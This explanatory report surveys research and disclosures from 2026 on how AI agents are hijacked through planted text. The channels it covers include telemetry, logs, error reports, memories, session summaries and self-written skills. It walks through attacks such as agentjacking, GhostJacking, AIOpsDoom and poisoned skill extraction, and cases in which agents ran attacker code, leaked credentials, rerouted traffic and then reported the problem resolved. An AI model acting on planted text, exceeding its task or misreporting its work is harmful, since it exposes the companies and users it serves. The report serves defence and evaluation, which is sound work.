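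This design was reasonable when only engineers read the reports. A false report might waste an engineer's morning, but an agent may act on it within minutes. Sentry's guidance for agents is stricter than its guidance on keys. In a skill for fixing reported errors, Sentry (2026) classifies all Sentry data as untrusted and warns that attackers can control error messages, request contents, tags, user details and "breadcrumbs", the recorded steps that led up to an error.

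Datadog uses a similar key, called a client token, which is also visible in the browser. Besides ordinary monitoring data, Datadog accepts reports that browsers send when a page violates its content security policy, the rules for what the page may load. An owner who lists only error reports could easily miss this source.

Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed Datadog tokens and nearly 2,400 exposed Sentry keys, according to SC Media. Outsiders can therefore write to many companies' telemetry, but the counts don't show how many of those companies have an agent reading it. An exposed key isn't a mistake in itself, since both products are designed to work with visible keys.

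Datadog customers can limit who can write by using an authenticated proxy, a server that sits between the browser and Datadog. The browser receives only a placeholder token, and the proxy replaces it with the real one after checking that the user has signed in. The inventory would then list the possible writers as signed-in users instead of anyone. Those users can still write whatever they like, but the company can trace it to an account.

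An outsider's text can reach the logs even when a firewall blocks the request. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that Cloudflare's firewall records suspicious requests word for word when it blocks them. An agent that reviews blocked requests therefore still reads the text.

### When agents acted on planted records

Tenet first tested this kind of access on Sentry, in an attack it called agentjacking and disclosed in June 2026. The researchers used the public keys to submit false errors that appeared to include Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent ran the researchers' code with the developer's permissions. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an 85% success rate across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the code even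 when they were prompted to ignore untrusted data.

SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026) reports that Tenet got its test code to run through the AI assistants of over 100 businesses, one of them a technology company in the Fortune 100. That result matters more than the success rate because it shows that real companies had already let agents that could run commands read from a source that strangers could write to.

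According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry accepted that the problem was real but made no fundamental change, calling the problem "technically not defensible". It did add a filter that blocks one specific string. Sentry would find it hard to tell false errors from real ones because both arrive with the same public key, so whoever connects an agent to the data has to guard against them.

Tenet presented a broader version, GhostJacking, at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. It covered three services:

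- **Cloudflare:** An agent reviewing blocked requests changed the records that direct a company's web and email traffic, sending both to the attacker. It then reported the problem as resolved.
- **Datadog:** Claude Code read a false alert, ran the attacker's code and gave away passwords and cloud credentials.
- **Sentry:** Seer repeated the planted advice as its own finding, and a second agent acted on it.

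The Cloudflare attack succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model. Tenet described this as "9 times out of 10". If that means nine successes in ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to almost 100%.

Estimates of how many companies are exposed vary even more. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure appears to be based on how many of them use the products, since 42% run Cloudflare and 48% run Datadog. A company that uses Cloudflare is exposed only if it also has an agent that reads the firewall's records and can change its settings. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a possibly susceptible setup, six of them confirmed Fortune 500 companies. Tenet's count is better evidence, though an outside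 search would probably miss many private setups.

Tenet sells a defence against these attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But its basic account is consistent with the vendors' documentation, and it reported the attacks to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June, before the talk.

### How much the model matters

Shah's study of cloud logs compares models more closely because each one faced the same records. Shah wrote 32 attacks and ten harmless controls and placed them in five kinds of cloud record, such as application logs and the output of automated builds. In April 2026, eight models each investigated every record five times, using tools that appeared to run commands but only recorded them. The instructions allowed the model to fix problems in one condition and required it to report its findings without fixing anything in another.

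| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on a harmless record | Ran the planted command when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 99% | 44% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 88% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 63% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33% | 41% | 0% | 1% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 16% | 58% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
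| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 16% | 18% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 0% | 0% |

The exact-match figures understate the influence of planted text. Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but in 19% of trials it ran a different dangerous command that it had devised itself. It ran none on the harmless records, so the planted text probably played a part. Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as on poisoned ones, which suggests a general readiness to act that is a risk even without an attack.

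Noticing an attack didn't always prevent harm. Sonnet flagged an injection in 72% of trials and Opus in 80%, but both sometimes ran dangerous commands. In one case, Gemini recognised a planted command as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outsider, and carried out the rest, which changed a setting on a live system.

Shah's tests found a 0% attack success rate against Sonnet 4.6, while Tenet reported 90% against the same model. The results are compatible because the model had different tools and records in each case. The attackers' effort may also have differed, since Shah used a fixed set of attacks, whereas Tenet described a laboratory test in which one AI session kept revising an attack until another accepted it. A good score on a fixed test therefore doesn't show that a model will resist an attacker who can keep trying.

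The effect of instructions also seems to depend on what they forbid. Tenet's agents ignored a warning about untrusted data, while Shah's instruction not to carry out fixes brought seven of the eight models to 2% or below. The studies used different agents, so their results aren't directly comparable. But an agent can follow "do not run fixes" without judging who wrote a log entry, and these attacks are designed to defeat that judgement.

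### False diagnoses that pass injection filters

AIOpsDoom, an attack presented at USENIX Security in 2026, gives AIOps agents a false explanation of a fault instead of an order. These agents diagnose problems in running computer systems and often have the power to fix them. *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, by Koetzle and Pasquini, describes the attack and the tests that Pasquini's team ran at RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference.

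The attacker in this study is an outsider who uses the target system in ordinary ways to make it record text of the attacker's choosing. The attacker doesn't need to know how the system works internally, which agent or model the company uses, which inputs end up in the telemetry or how the telemetry is structured. The recorded text looks like evidence of a plausible cause with a plausible remedy, which is the action the attacker wants. The researchers call this adversarial reward hacking because it exploits the agent's drive to complete its task, which is to find a cause and fix it.

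The attack succeeded 89.2% of the time on average across all the agents and models tested. It succeeded 82% of the time against the most sophisticated agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so a better agent and a stronger model helped only a little.

The researchers also tested the attack against three injection detectors. It got past Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's PromptGuard 2 every time, and past DataSentinel, a newer method that trains a language model to spot injections, 85% of the time. Koetzle and Pasquini say the filters missed the attack because they were trained on ordinary injections, which look too different from a false diagnosis.

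Shah found much the same with attacks that did contain commands. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32, Google's caught none, and an open-source filter caught one but also flagged a harmless record. Amazon's didn't inspect the results of an agent's tools. All the filters detected the same attacks once Shah removed the surrounding log format, whose timestamps, service names and error codes had made the planted text look like normal operational material.

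These results expose a gap in a common kind of instruction. Sentry's *fix-issue*, a skill for an agent that repairs the company's JavaScript code, treats the title, text and comments of a public issue as untrusted data. The agent may use them "as facts" but must not follow any instructions in them. This rule helps against planted instructions but offers little protection against a planted falsehood, which the agent might accept as fact. Sentry limits the possible damage by forbidding the agent to change dependencies or any code that contacts outside services, and it runs an injection check before the agent starts.

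The inventory therefore still lists a field as writable by outsiders even if a filter checks it. AIOpsShield, a defence built by the same researchers, removes such fields before the agent sees them, which requires knowing where they are.

### A case where the agent refused

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that connects to a user's email, cloud services and computer, and it can read its own logs to diagnose problems. In *Log poisoning in AI agents*, Kerkhofs (2026) reports that researchers at Eye Security found a way for an outsider to write nearly 15 kilobytes of text into those logs if the assistant was reachable from the internet, because OpenClaw logged some headers without cleaning or shortening them. Planting text in a log doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on it.

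In Eye Security's sandbox test, OpenClaw detected the planted text, raised an alert and refused to act. OpenClaw's developers fixed the logging flaw before the company published the finding. The test was a single proof of concept, and Kerkhofs doesn't say which model OpenClaw was using, so it isn't evidence that OpenClaw would resist a more persistent attacker. It does show why the inventory should record write access even where the model is expected to refuse. The write access was a specific flaw that the developers could fix, but the refusal depended on the model and could change with an update.

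These tests used GPT-4o from 2024, GPT-4.1 from 2025 and Claude models from early 2026, and their makers have since released stronger models. Newer models generally resist injection better, so the success rates may well be lower now, but these results can't show by how much. Owners can measure this for the model they use with the test records and tools Shah published, though who can write to a source doesn't depend on the model.

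### Immediate actions and proposed changes

In all of the successful attacks above, the agents ran code, changed traffic records or carried out a repair without anyone reviewing the change first. The altered Cloudflare records would stay in place until someone noticed them, and Tenet says attackers could also leave backdoors in an agent's configuration, memory and tools. An owner should therefore look for lasting changes that an agent can make without approval, as well as those that arrive as pull requests.

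Sentry has a service, also powered by Seer, that covers the steps from telemetry to the gate. Sentry's *Autofix* describes four steps, in which Seer finds the cause of an error, plans a solution, writes the code and revises the pull request. If the customer turns on automation, Seer can start by itself once an error has at least ten events, has occurred in the past fourteen days and a machine-learning model rates it as fixable. The customer decides whether Seer stops after the diagnosis, the plan or drafting a pull request. Seer can also pass its diagnosis and plan to another company's coding agent, such as Claude or Cursor.

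The inventory entry for Sentry's error reports should record where the process stops, because that determines what an outsider's text could lead to. If it stops after the diagnosis, the worst direct result is a misleading report. If it continues to a pull request, a person may be reviewing code written in response to an error that a stranger submitted. Sentry uses the ten-event minimum to judge whether a problem is worth investigating, not to keep attackers out. Anyone with the public key can submit events, so an owner who wants a threshold to provide some security would do better to count separate signed-in users.

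The pull request then adds new inputs. Sentry lets Seer revise its code in response to failed tests and reviewers' comments. Seer responds to human reviewers only if they have write access to the repository, which keeps out comments from the general public. It also responds to automated reviewers, so the inventory should include whatever those tools read.

The diagnosis can even affect who reviews the fix. In a workflow Sentry uses itself, Claude asks Seer to suggest a reviewer for each Autofix pull request, and Seer picks the person who has worked most closely with the code its diagnosis flagged. That is usually a good choice, but if the diagnosis flags the wrong code, the request may go to someone who doesn't know the code at fault.

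None of the success rates above measures how often planted text would become a pull request, let alone an approved one. The rate could be lower, because an agent has to turn the text into working code and a person can refuse it. It could also be higher at the proposal stage, since a model that won't run a risky command may still recommend one to a human. Shah's report-only test is closest to the early stages of an improvement loop, where agents investigate and report their findings. Almost all the models stopped running planted commands in that test, but Shah didn't check the reports, so a model that scored 0% might still have presented the attacker's explanation as its own conclusion.

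## How rewriting hides where text came from

A model that reads an attacker's explanation of a fault can report it as its own conclusion. The attacker doesn't need a special technique to hide the source, because summaries are meant to leave out detail and can easily omit who made a claim.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways outside text can gain trust without anyone trustworthy vouching for it. An agent may summarise the text in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat it, or an outsider may plant several items that seem to agree.

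### Summaries, trusted tools and false agreement

In Louck's example of the summary channel, an agent reads a web page containing a standing order to leak customer data, then saves a note about the page in its own words. Weeks later a user raises the subject, and the agent recalls the note and sends the data. A filter that checks the note's text finds ordinary wording, and a defence that checks where the note came from identifies the agent as the source. Louck tested both kinds of defence on eight models, and up to 68% of laundered attacks succeeded.

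Every loop described so far has a step like this, as when the cottage company's triage agent turns guests' tickets into internal issues.

Sentry's Seer is an example of the trusted-tool channel. According to SC Media, Seer repeated the attacker's remedy as its own finding in Tenet's GhostJacking test, and the second agent, the coding agent Cursor, trusted it and ran the attacker's package. Cursor might have treated a raw error report with caution, but it received a diagnosis from a product its owner had chosen. Seer's analysis also rewrote the original text, so the handoff used two of Louck's channels.

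A defence against false claims from the web can fail when the claims arrive through a trusted tool. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a memory system that limits how much a claim from the web can change what an agent believes. A false claim that a company had switched databases never changed the system's answer when it came straight from the web, but always did when it came through a trusted tool. Keeping the claim labelled as web content as it passed through the tool brought the rate back to zero, though the researchers left tracking labels through real tools to future work. The limit also made the system reject a true correction that came from the web.

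*LaunderBench* (2026) tested false agreement by giving models five pages about an invented claim that rested on one weak source. GPT-4o-mini presented the claim as established in 96 of 100 scenarios, but in only 4 when it was explicitly warned. The model could follow a warning but didn't identify the weakness from the pages alone. In related tests, GPT-4o-mini made the same mistake on 13 to 21 of 30 items, and Anthropic's Opus made it on none. Stating the type of source eliminated the mistake for every model tested this way, while showing which pages cited which barely helped GPT-4o-mini.

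The design of loops that group similar reports exposes them to false agreement, because an outsider who can send one record can usually send enough to cross a threshold such as Factory's or Sentry's.

### Harmful records that become harmless-looking skills

In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder a harmful record is to detect once an agent has turned it into a skill. They wrote 65 records of agents at work in which a harmful action, such as sending data to an outsider or raising an account's access rights, looked like routine business. SkillX, a system that extracts reusable skills from past work, produced 264 skills from these records. A language model judge flagged 98.5% of the records but only 11.4% of the skills. A simpler detector that searches for risky patterns flagged 44.6% of the records and 11.0% of the skills.

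The fall from 98.5% to 11.4% probably overstates the effect. SkillX made about four skills from each record, and some of them may have contained only the harmless parts, in which case the judge was right to pass them. A second system, Anything2Skill, gives a fairer comparison because it made roughly one skill per record. The judge flagged every record but only 44.4% of the skills, which is a smaller drop but still means that more than half of the skills passed.

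Anything2Skill made skills from 27 of the 65 disguised records, but from none of another 65 that described the same kinds of action in openly malicious terms. Extraction therefore filtered out the obvious attacks and left those that were harder to recognise.

The skills' names and descriptions explain part of the judge's failure. When Ying and colleagues showed it only the code of 30 SkillX skills, it flagged 36.7% of them, but it flagged only 10% when they added the names and descriptions. SkillX had generated those descriptions itself, so the pipeline's own text made the judge less likely to flag its skills. An owner who uses a model to review skills can also run it on the code alone and look closely at any skill where the two verdicts differ.

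DeepSeek-v4-flash did all the extracting and judging in these tests, so other models might do better. The researchers also placed the poisoned records in the system themselves. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026), the attacker only submits tasks, and the system's own agent writes the poisoned records while carrying out those tasks. Checks on the finished skills gave limited protection. A label naming only each record's author would not have helped, because the author was the owner's agent.

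### Three poisoned records in thirty

In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack called PoisonedEvolution on two systems that write skills from many records at once. SkillClaw pools sessions from different users. Trace2Skill analyses successes and failures separately, then merges the lessons. In each trial, the researchers poisoned three of 30 records and checked whether a behaviour the attacker wanted appeared in a spreadsheet skill.

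The four behaviours were leaking data, deleting source files, fetching software packages from the attacker's source and switching off safety checks. The researchers used inert markers in place of real targets and never carried out the actions. The attacker could read the existing skill but couldn't see the other records or the instructions given to the model that wrote the skill.

The behaviour entered the skill in 546 of 600 trials on SkillClaw (91%) and 369 of 600 on Trace2Skill (61.5%). On SkillClaw, the rate ranged from 70% when GPT-5.4 wrote the skill to 100% with two other models.

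These rates measure the text of the skill, not whether an agent would later act on it. The researchers had also switched off two optional SkillClaw checks, one of session quality and one of new skills before publication. Neither check examines who supplied a record, so they might not have stopped the attack, but the main results can't show whether they would have.

PoisonedEvolution has to meet three conditions, and a defender can intervene at each one.

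Inclusion means the poisoned records reach the model that writes the skill. An owner can limit who contributes to the pool and how many records each account may add. The study didn't test these limits, because the poisoned records always entered by the normal route.

Attribution means the model treats the behaviour as the cause of a success, or its absence as the cause of a failure. The behaviour entered the skill in 8 of 25 trials when the records merely mentioned it in one place, and in all 25 when they made it appear responsible for the result. An owner can test the supposed lesson by repeating the task without it. If the task still succeeds, the lesson is at best unnecessary.

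Realisation means that the behaviour survives summarising and merging and ends up in the finished skill. At this stage, the owner can compare the old and new skills and require a list of supporting records for every added rule. A rule based on three records from one new account deserves a closer look than one based on thirty from long-standing customers.

Repetition mattered more than the poisoned share of the pool. In a smaller test with a pool of 30 records, the attack succeeded in 5 of 25 trials with one poisoned record, 21 with two and all 25 with three. With three poisoned records in a pool of 100, it still succeeded in 22 of 25 trials. The 250-document study found a similar pattern in training data.

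The kind of lesson a system looks for also affected what got through. Changes that switched off safety checks entered the skill in 146 of 150 trials on SkillClaw but only 28 of 150 on Trace2Skill, which was analysing failed tasks. The researchers suggest that weakening a check doesn't look like a fix for a failed spreadsheet task. Deleting files and changing the package source looked more like fixes, and these changes entered the skill in 124 and 116 of 150 trials. Most improvement loops also start from a fault, so harmful changes that resemble fixes are probably the most worrying.

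Chen, Jiang and colleagues also piloted a defence called a provenance-diversity gate. It accepts a new behaviour only if at least three users and three separate groups of records support it, rejects one that a single source dominates, and gives less weight to records with very similar wording. It blocked all 25 attacks that came from a single group of records and accepted the one legitimate example the researchers tried. One example is too few to estimate how often the gate would reject legitimate behaviours, and the researchers assumed that the system already had the records correctly grouped.

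The gate depends on reliable identities, so it would do little for browser error reports, which anyone can send. It would also hold back a fix for a real fault that only one customer had noticed, so an owner might send such cases to a person instead of dropping them.

Even careful counting of the records that support a rule could fail over time. Once a poisoned skill is in use, later agents follow it and produce new records of the same behaviour, which then look like independent support. The researchers stopped after one round and didn't measure this. An owner can reduce the risk by not counting records that an agent produced while already following the rule.

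### A weak attack can still lose the origin

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured the loss of information about where text came from separately from the success of attacks. In their tests, an agent reads outside text during one task and saves a memory of it. In a later task, the agent can take a high-risk action, such as a purchase or a deletion, that the user never authorised.

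In one setting, the small model Qwen2.5-3B wrote the memories, and the 96 attacks were based on AgentDojo, a standard collection of injection tests. Only 8.3% of the attacks succeeded, but 99% of the memories presented the outsider's text as the user's history, an established way of working, or something the user had confirmed. When the agent stored the original text instead, every attack succeeded.

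Summarising weakened the immediate attack, but it also left a store of memories with false origins that a different agent or task might act on. An owner who measured only successful attacks would miss these memories and overrate summarising as a defence. The success rate also rose to 49% when a larger model from the same family wrote the memories.

Asking the model to mention sources in its summaries didn't fix the problem. In the same AgentDojo setting, memories with readable notes about their source led to an attack success rate of 21.9%, higher than the rate without notes. Stating the source type did work for every model in *LaunderBench*, but there the researchers supplied the label and measured how firmly a model would state a claim. In Xu's tests, a model wrote the notes itself, and the agent could still act on whatever followed them.

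The researchers' defence, a memory firewall, keeps the label outside the model's control. The platform records the channel each piece of information arrived through. When the agent proposes an action, the firewall finds the memories that supplied the action's details, such as the recipient or the file, and applies the trust level of the least trusted one. Outside text is enough to justify looking something up, but a purchase, deletion or message needs a confirmation that the platform recorded from the user.

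When the firewall's records were accurate, it blocked every unauthorised high-risk action, and nearly all confirmed actions still worked. When the researchers removed 20% of the source labels, the firewall still stopped every attack but let through only 81.4% of legitimate actions. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

If this design were used in an improvement loop, an attack could still get through at the approval step. The firewall accepts any genuine confirmation, and Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that trick a real person into giving one. In a loop, a person confirms by approving a proposed change, and they may have read only a rewritten description that hides the injected text's origin.

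### When an agent condenses its own session

When a long-running coding agent fills its context window, the harness has a model summarize the conversation, discards the original and continues from the summary. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested this step in nine widely used harnesses by planting a false approval in material the agent read.

Five of the harnesses (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) turn the conversation into one block of plain text, with a written marker showing whether each message came from the user or a tool. Outside text can imitate this marker. In these five, the summary recorded the false approval as the user's instruction in 87% to 100% of runs, depending on the harness. The other four (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue) keep the source of each message in a separate field that outside text can't alter, and this error never occurred in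 their runs. Each harness had 15 runs across three models.

The fault was therefore in the harness's code, and developers can fix it without a better model. They can neutralise imitation markers in outside text before building the block, or keep the sources in a separate field. In pi, the same text ended up as a user instruction in 87% of runs with the imitation marker and 6% without it.

Dabirsiaghi also ran the whole sequence in pi with a scripted user. The agent read a planted web page, inspected the script the page recommended and refused to run it. After pi summarized the session and the user asked what came next, the agent ran the script in three of six trials, compared with none of the five matching trials without the planted line. In one recorded trial, the summary kept the agent's security concerns about the script and added that the user had approved it.

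A refusal gave strong protection when it survived the condensing step. In a separate test, the session included a careful inspection and a reasoned refusal, which nearly always stayed in the summary. The agent then ran the script in one of 40 runs with planted text. Owners can have agents record why they rejected something and store those records outside the conversation, where condensing can't remove them.

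Condensing the session again doesn't remove laundered approvals. Over five rounds in pi, the share of sessions containing one stayed at 67%, so the first round is the most important one to protect.

For harnesses that still use plain text, Dabirsiaghi built a check that compares everything the summary attributes to the user with what the user wrote. It caught 77% of the laundered approvals and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate statements. An exact-match version caught nearly all of the laundered approvals but downgraded at least 72% of legitimate statements. No one has tested the check against an attacker who imitates the user's phrasing.

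In a coding session, the user is normally the developer, whose instructions the agent should follow, but in the customer transcripts that an improvement loop reads, the user is an outsider. A later agent can therefore trust a message too much even when the harness correctly labels it as the user's, unless the label also shows which system's user wrote it.

### When screening before the summary works

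Screening records before any agent summarises them may not prevent this. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, tested this with hostile language by simulating 200 pairs of online discussions in which the first agent to reply was either hostile or constructive. Later agents saw the previous message and a running summary. A standard classifier rated every summary as harmless, yet the later agents' replies had an average toxicity score of 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one.

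Cleaning the finished summaries reduced that 0.140 gap only to 0.086 or 0.103, depending on the method. Cleaning each message before it entered the summary reduced it to below 0.001. Early cleaning also kept later agents from seeing the hostile messages directly, which probably explains some of the improvement. Still, the result is consistent with *SkillJack*, where the judge detected almost every harmful record but few of the skills. PostHog is therefore right to filter malicious signals at the start of its pipeline.

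Screening works when the harm is visible in the original text, as it is with insults. An attack on an improvement loop may contain no visible harm, as AIOpsDoom's false diagnoses showed. A customer's false report of a fault can read exactly like a true one, so a filter can't tell from the text whether the report is true. The loop has an investigating agent to find that out.

False alarms limit how strict the screen can be. On a day like the one in Factory's sample report, a screen that wrongly flagged 1% of sessions would set aside about 19 harmless ones, which might include sessions from the frustrated customers the loop was built to find.

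A screen that reads one record at a time can also miss an attack spread across several. PoisonedEvolution depended on repetition, and a summary might combine fragments that are harmless separately, though Dabirsiaghi did not test this. Early screening is still worthwhile because it removes obvious attacks when they are easiest to recognise. The loop should continue to treat a record that passes as text from an outsider.

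### Auditing each rewriting step

An owner can find where a loop loses track of where text came from by sending a harmless claim through it and comparing the text before and after each step. In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues recommend naming the exact step at which information changed its role, for example from evidence to instruction. This is more useful than a verdict on the whole loop because the owner then knows which prompt or code to repair.

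Suppose the cottage company has added a step that groups similar issues. A tester uses an ordinary guest account on a test copy of the site to send three support tickets claiming that the site charged the cleaning fee twice. The claim is false. The test uses a distinctive claim instead of a unique string, because a summary can drop the string and keep the idea. The results might look like this:

| Step | Text after the step | What changed |
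|---|---|---|
| Guest sends a ticket | "I think I paid the cleaning fee twice" | Nothing yet |
| Triage agent files an issue | "A guest reports paying the cleaning fee twice" | The wording, but the source is still clear |
| Grouping step combines the issues | "Cleaning fee charged twice (three reports)" | A claim became a fact, and one guest became three reports |
| Repair agent investigates | "Cause: pricing code adds the fee twice" | The guest's claim became the agent's diagnosis |
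| Repair agent opens a pull request | "Fix duplicate cleaning fee" | The guest has disappeared |

If someone merged that change, the company might stop charging a fee it was owed. The claim's origin first disappeared at the grouping step, so the repair starts there. That step could count separate accounts instead of tickets and keep the word "reports" attached to the claim.

For each step, the tester can ask:

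- Can a reader still tell that an outsider made the claim?
- If the claim was unconfirmed before the step, is it still marked as unconfirmed?
- Do the numbers count separate people or only separate records?
- Has a description of a problem turned into an instruction to do something?
- Can the reader open the original record?

Agents can lose track of whether a claim was confirmed even when no attacker interferes, so the question is easy to neglect. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) studied ordinary handoffs between agents and found that they can pass on a claim of authorisation while weakening or dropping the note that nobody has verified it. The next agent may take the missing warning as a sign that someone checked.

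A diagnosis can gain trust without laundering if evidence that outsiders didn't write supports it. If the repair agent makes a test booking and the site charges the fee twice, the diagnosis rests on the test. It still rests on what the guest wrote if the agent only read the tickets and found some pricing code that might be to blame. The tester should ask what supports each conclusion apart from outsiders' text. More telemetry doesn't count as support if the same outsider could have written it.

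The audit also needs a task long enough to make the harness condense its session, since a short test would never reach that step. An engineer can check the harness's code at the same time to see whether it stores each message's source in a separate field.

Each step needs to be tested several times because a model may phrase the same summary differently each time. A step that keeps the origin in all 20 runs could still lose it up to about 14% of the time. If it keeps the origin in all 60 runs, that upper limit falls to about 5%. The owner should repeat the audit after changing a model or a summarising prompt, since either change can alter what the summaries leave out.

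## Keeping the origin of text attached to the change it causes

Once an audit has found the step where a loop loses track of a claim's source, the owner has to choose a way to preserve that information. The simplest is to delete outsiders' text before any agent reads it, so there is nothing to track. If the loop needs the text, the owner can record which earlier items each new item came from, or set each record's authority when it arrives and prevent anything the agents write from raising it.

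### Removing outsiders' text from telemetry

AIOpsShield removes outsiders' text from logs, metrics and traces and leaves the rest. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues present it in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* as a defense against their own attack, AIOpsDoom. It relies on three features of telemetry. A program writes a limited set of messages that its owner can list in advance, and most of those messages have a fixed structure. The researchers also argue that an agent can usually diagnose a fault without the text a visitor typed.

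AIOpsShield is set up before the agent starts work. A crawler lists the places where the application accepts input, and the owner adds any it missed. Another tool then automates the unique-string check used for the input inventory, and AIOpsShield also looks for copies of the string whose capitalization or encoding has changed. For each message that contains the string, a language model writes a template that separates the fixed parts from the variable ones, and AIOpsShield marks the part that held the string as untrusted. Because a model writes the templates, the researchers suggest that a person check them.

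When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield matches each entry against the templates and replaces every untrusted value with a placeholder such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still link forty errors to one visitor. Engineers can still read the original logs.

The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. AIOpsShield reduced the attacks' success rate on these applications from about 90% to zero. An attack could still get through in a message that the setup missed or that had too little structure for a template. The defence covers only telemetry, so it doesn't stop attacks through a poisoned document or tool.

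The evidence that cleaning the telemetry doesn't make agents less successful is weaker. Over 12 tasks with three runs each, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs with the original telemetry and 17 of 36 with the cleaned version. A test this small could miss a drop of ten or twenty percentage points. Five of the tasks couldn't show a drop because the agent failed every run with both versions. All 12 tasks involved either a wrong network port or a missing database user, and neither fault is related to what a visitor typed.

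Some faults are caused by the text a user enters. Suppose a guest searches the cottage company's site for "12 août", French for 12 August, and the page fails because the date code can't handle the accented letter. The log records a server error and the search text. AIOpsShield would replace that text with something like "SearchTerm#7", so the repair agent would see the error but not the text that caused it.

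*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which concerns agents that investigate break-ins, proposes keeping such fields but separating them from the ones the provider wrote. The system limits their length, neutralises special characters, marks their boundaries clearly and tells the model that they are data. This would preserve the accent, but it would also leave a false diagnosis in place, because a false diagnosis contains no instruction for the model to ignore.

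The cottage company could instead have ordinary code describe the search text without repeating it, for example by recording that it was seven characters long and included a letter outside the English alphabet. That would be enough to find this fault, but it wouldn't work for a support ticket, where the guest's own words are the whole record.

### Tracking what each item came from

A loop that reads tickets has to keep their text and track where it is used. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a way to do this for agents' long-term memory. Each saved memory has a digital signature, which shows who wrote it, and a list of its parents, the items the agent had in view when it saved the memory. Each parent has a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the new memory.

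The simplest method gives every item in view a weight of 1. A second language model can instead estimate the weights, which avoids marking a memory as untrusted because of a page that was open but contributed nothing.

A new memory takes the least trusted label among its parents whose weight exceeds a threshold. When the agent proposes a sensitive action, such as sending money, a gate checks the memories that led to it and can block the action if any of them derives from outside text. The agent can still use the same memories to answer a question.

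In scripted tests of three kinds of memory attack, signatures alone stopped one kind and MemLineage stopped all three. The scripts fixed both the attacks and the weights, so the tests confirm that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how often it would stop attacks in real use. In a small test with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the planted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

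MemLineage's default setting has a serious gap. If no parent exceeds the threshold, the new memory counts as trusted. Ouyang and Hou show three ways this can go wrong:

- The agent saves a memory without recording the outside text as a parent.
- The outside text gets a low weight while trusted items get high ones. With a threshold of 0.3, a weight of 0.2 was low enough to lose the label.
- The weights shrink as agents keep rewriting the text.

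Shrinking weights matter most for an improvement loop. A loop that turns a ticket into an issue, a group of issues, a diagnosis, a plan and a pull request rewrites the outside text five times. Suppose the second model gives that text a weight of 0.9 at the first rewriting and 30% less at each later one. The weights are then 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3 the pull request loses the label. An owner who tested the threshold on a single summary would set it too high.

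The strict settings block any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded parent, count every parent with a weight above zero, and lower the threshold for long chains. Together they blocked all three failures. In a small test, the rule against memories without parents also blocked one of four harmless tasks, in which the user had directly saved a reminder to send an email.

Louck found that making a lineage defence stricter didn't stop attacks through a trusted tool. The test used a simplified defence modelled on MemLineage. When the defence refused everything of unclear origin, the success rate of attacks through the agent's own summaries fell from 78% to 0%, but attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time. The defence now also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear. In the tool attacks, the lineage record correctly showed that the text had come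 from a trusted tool, but it left out what the tool had read.

### Fixing authority at the moment of writing

In Louck's own construction, the platform sets limits on what an item may cause as soon as the item enters memory. It records the channel the item arrived through, such as the user's prompt, an authenticated tool or a web page, regardless of the item's content. Outside text cannot authorise actions. An agent's own notes may inform a decision, while the user and trusted tools can authorise one.

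The argument for this design rests on a definition. Let D(x) be the label that a defence D gives to an item x, with the labels in the order untrusted < agent < trusted. Let τ be any sequence of the three laundering channels, which are summarising, repetition by a trusted tool and false agreement. The defence is malleable if there is some x and some τ for which

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

and non-malleable if D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x) for every x and every τ. In words, a defence is malleable if an attacker can give an item more authority by having it reworded, repeated or apparently confirmed, without anyone trustworthy agreeing to it.

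Louck then states three theorems about a small formal model of an agent that writes, retrieves and acts on memories:

1. **Checking text or lineage is not enough.** Any gate that decides from an item's content, or from a lineage record that depends on the content, is malleable and lets some attack through. The shortest example is an attack through the agent's own summary.
2. **Labelling at the moment of writing is necessary.** If the model leaves this step out, an attack becomes possible.
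3. **Labelling plus controlled promotion is enough.** If authority follows origin and can rise only by the two routes described below, the defence is non-malleable and no attack succeeds.

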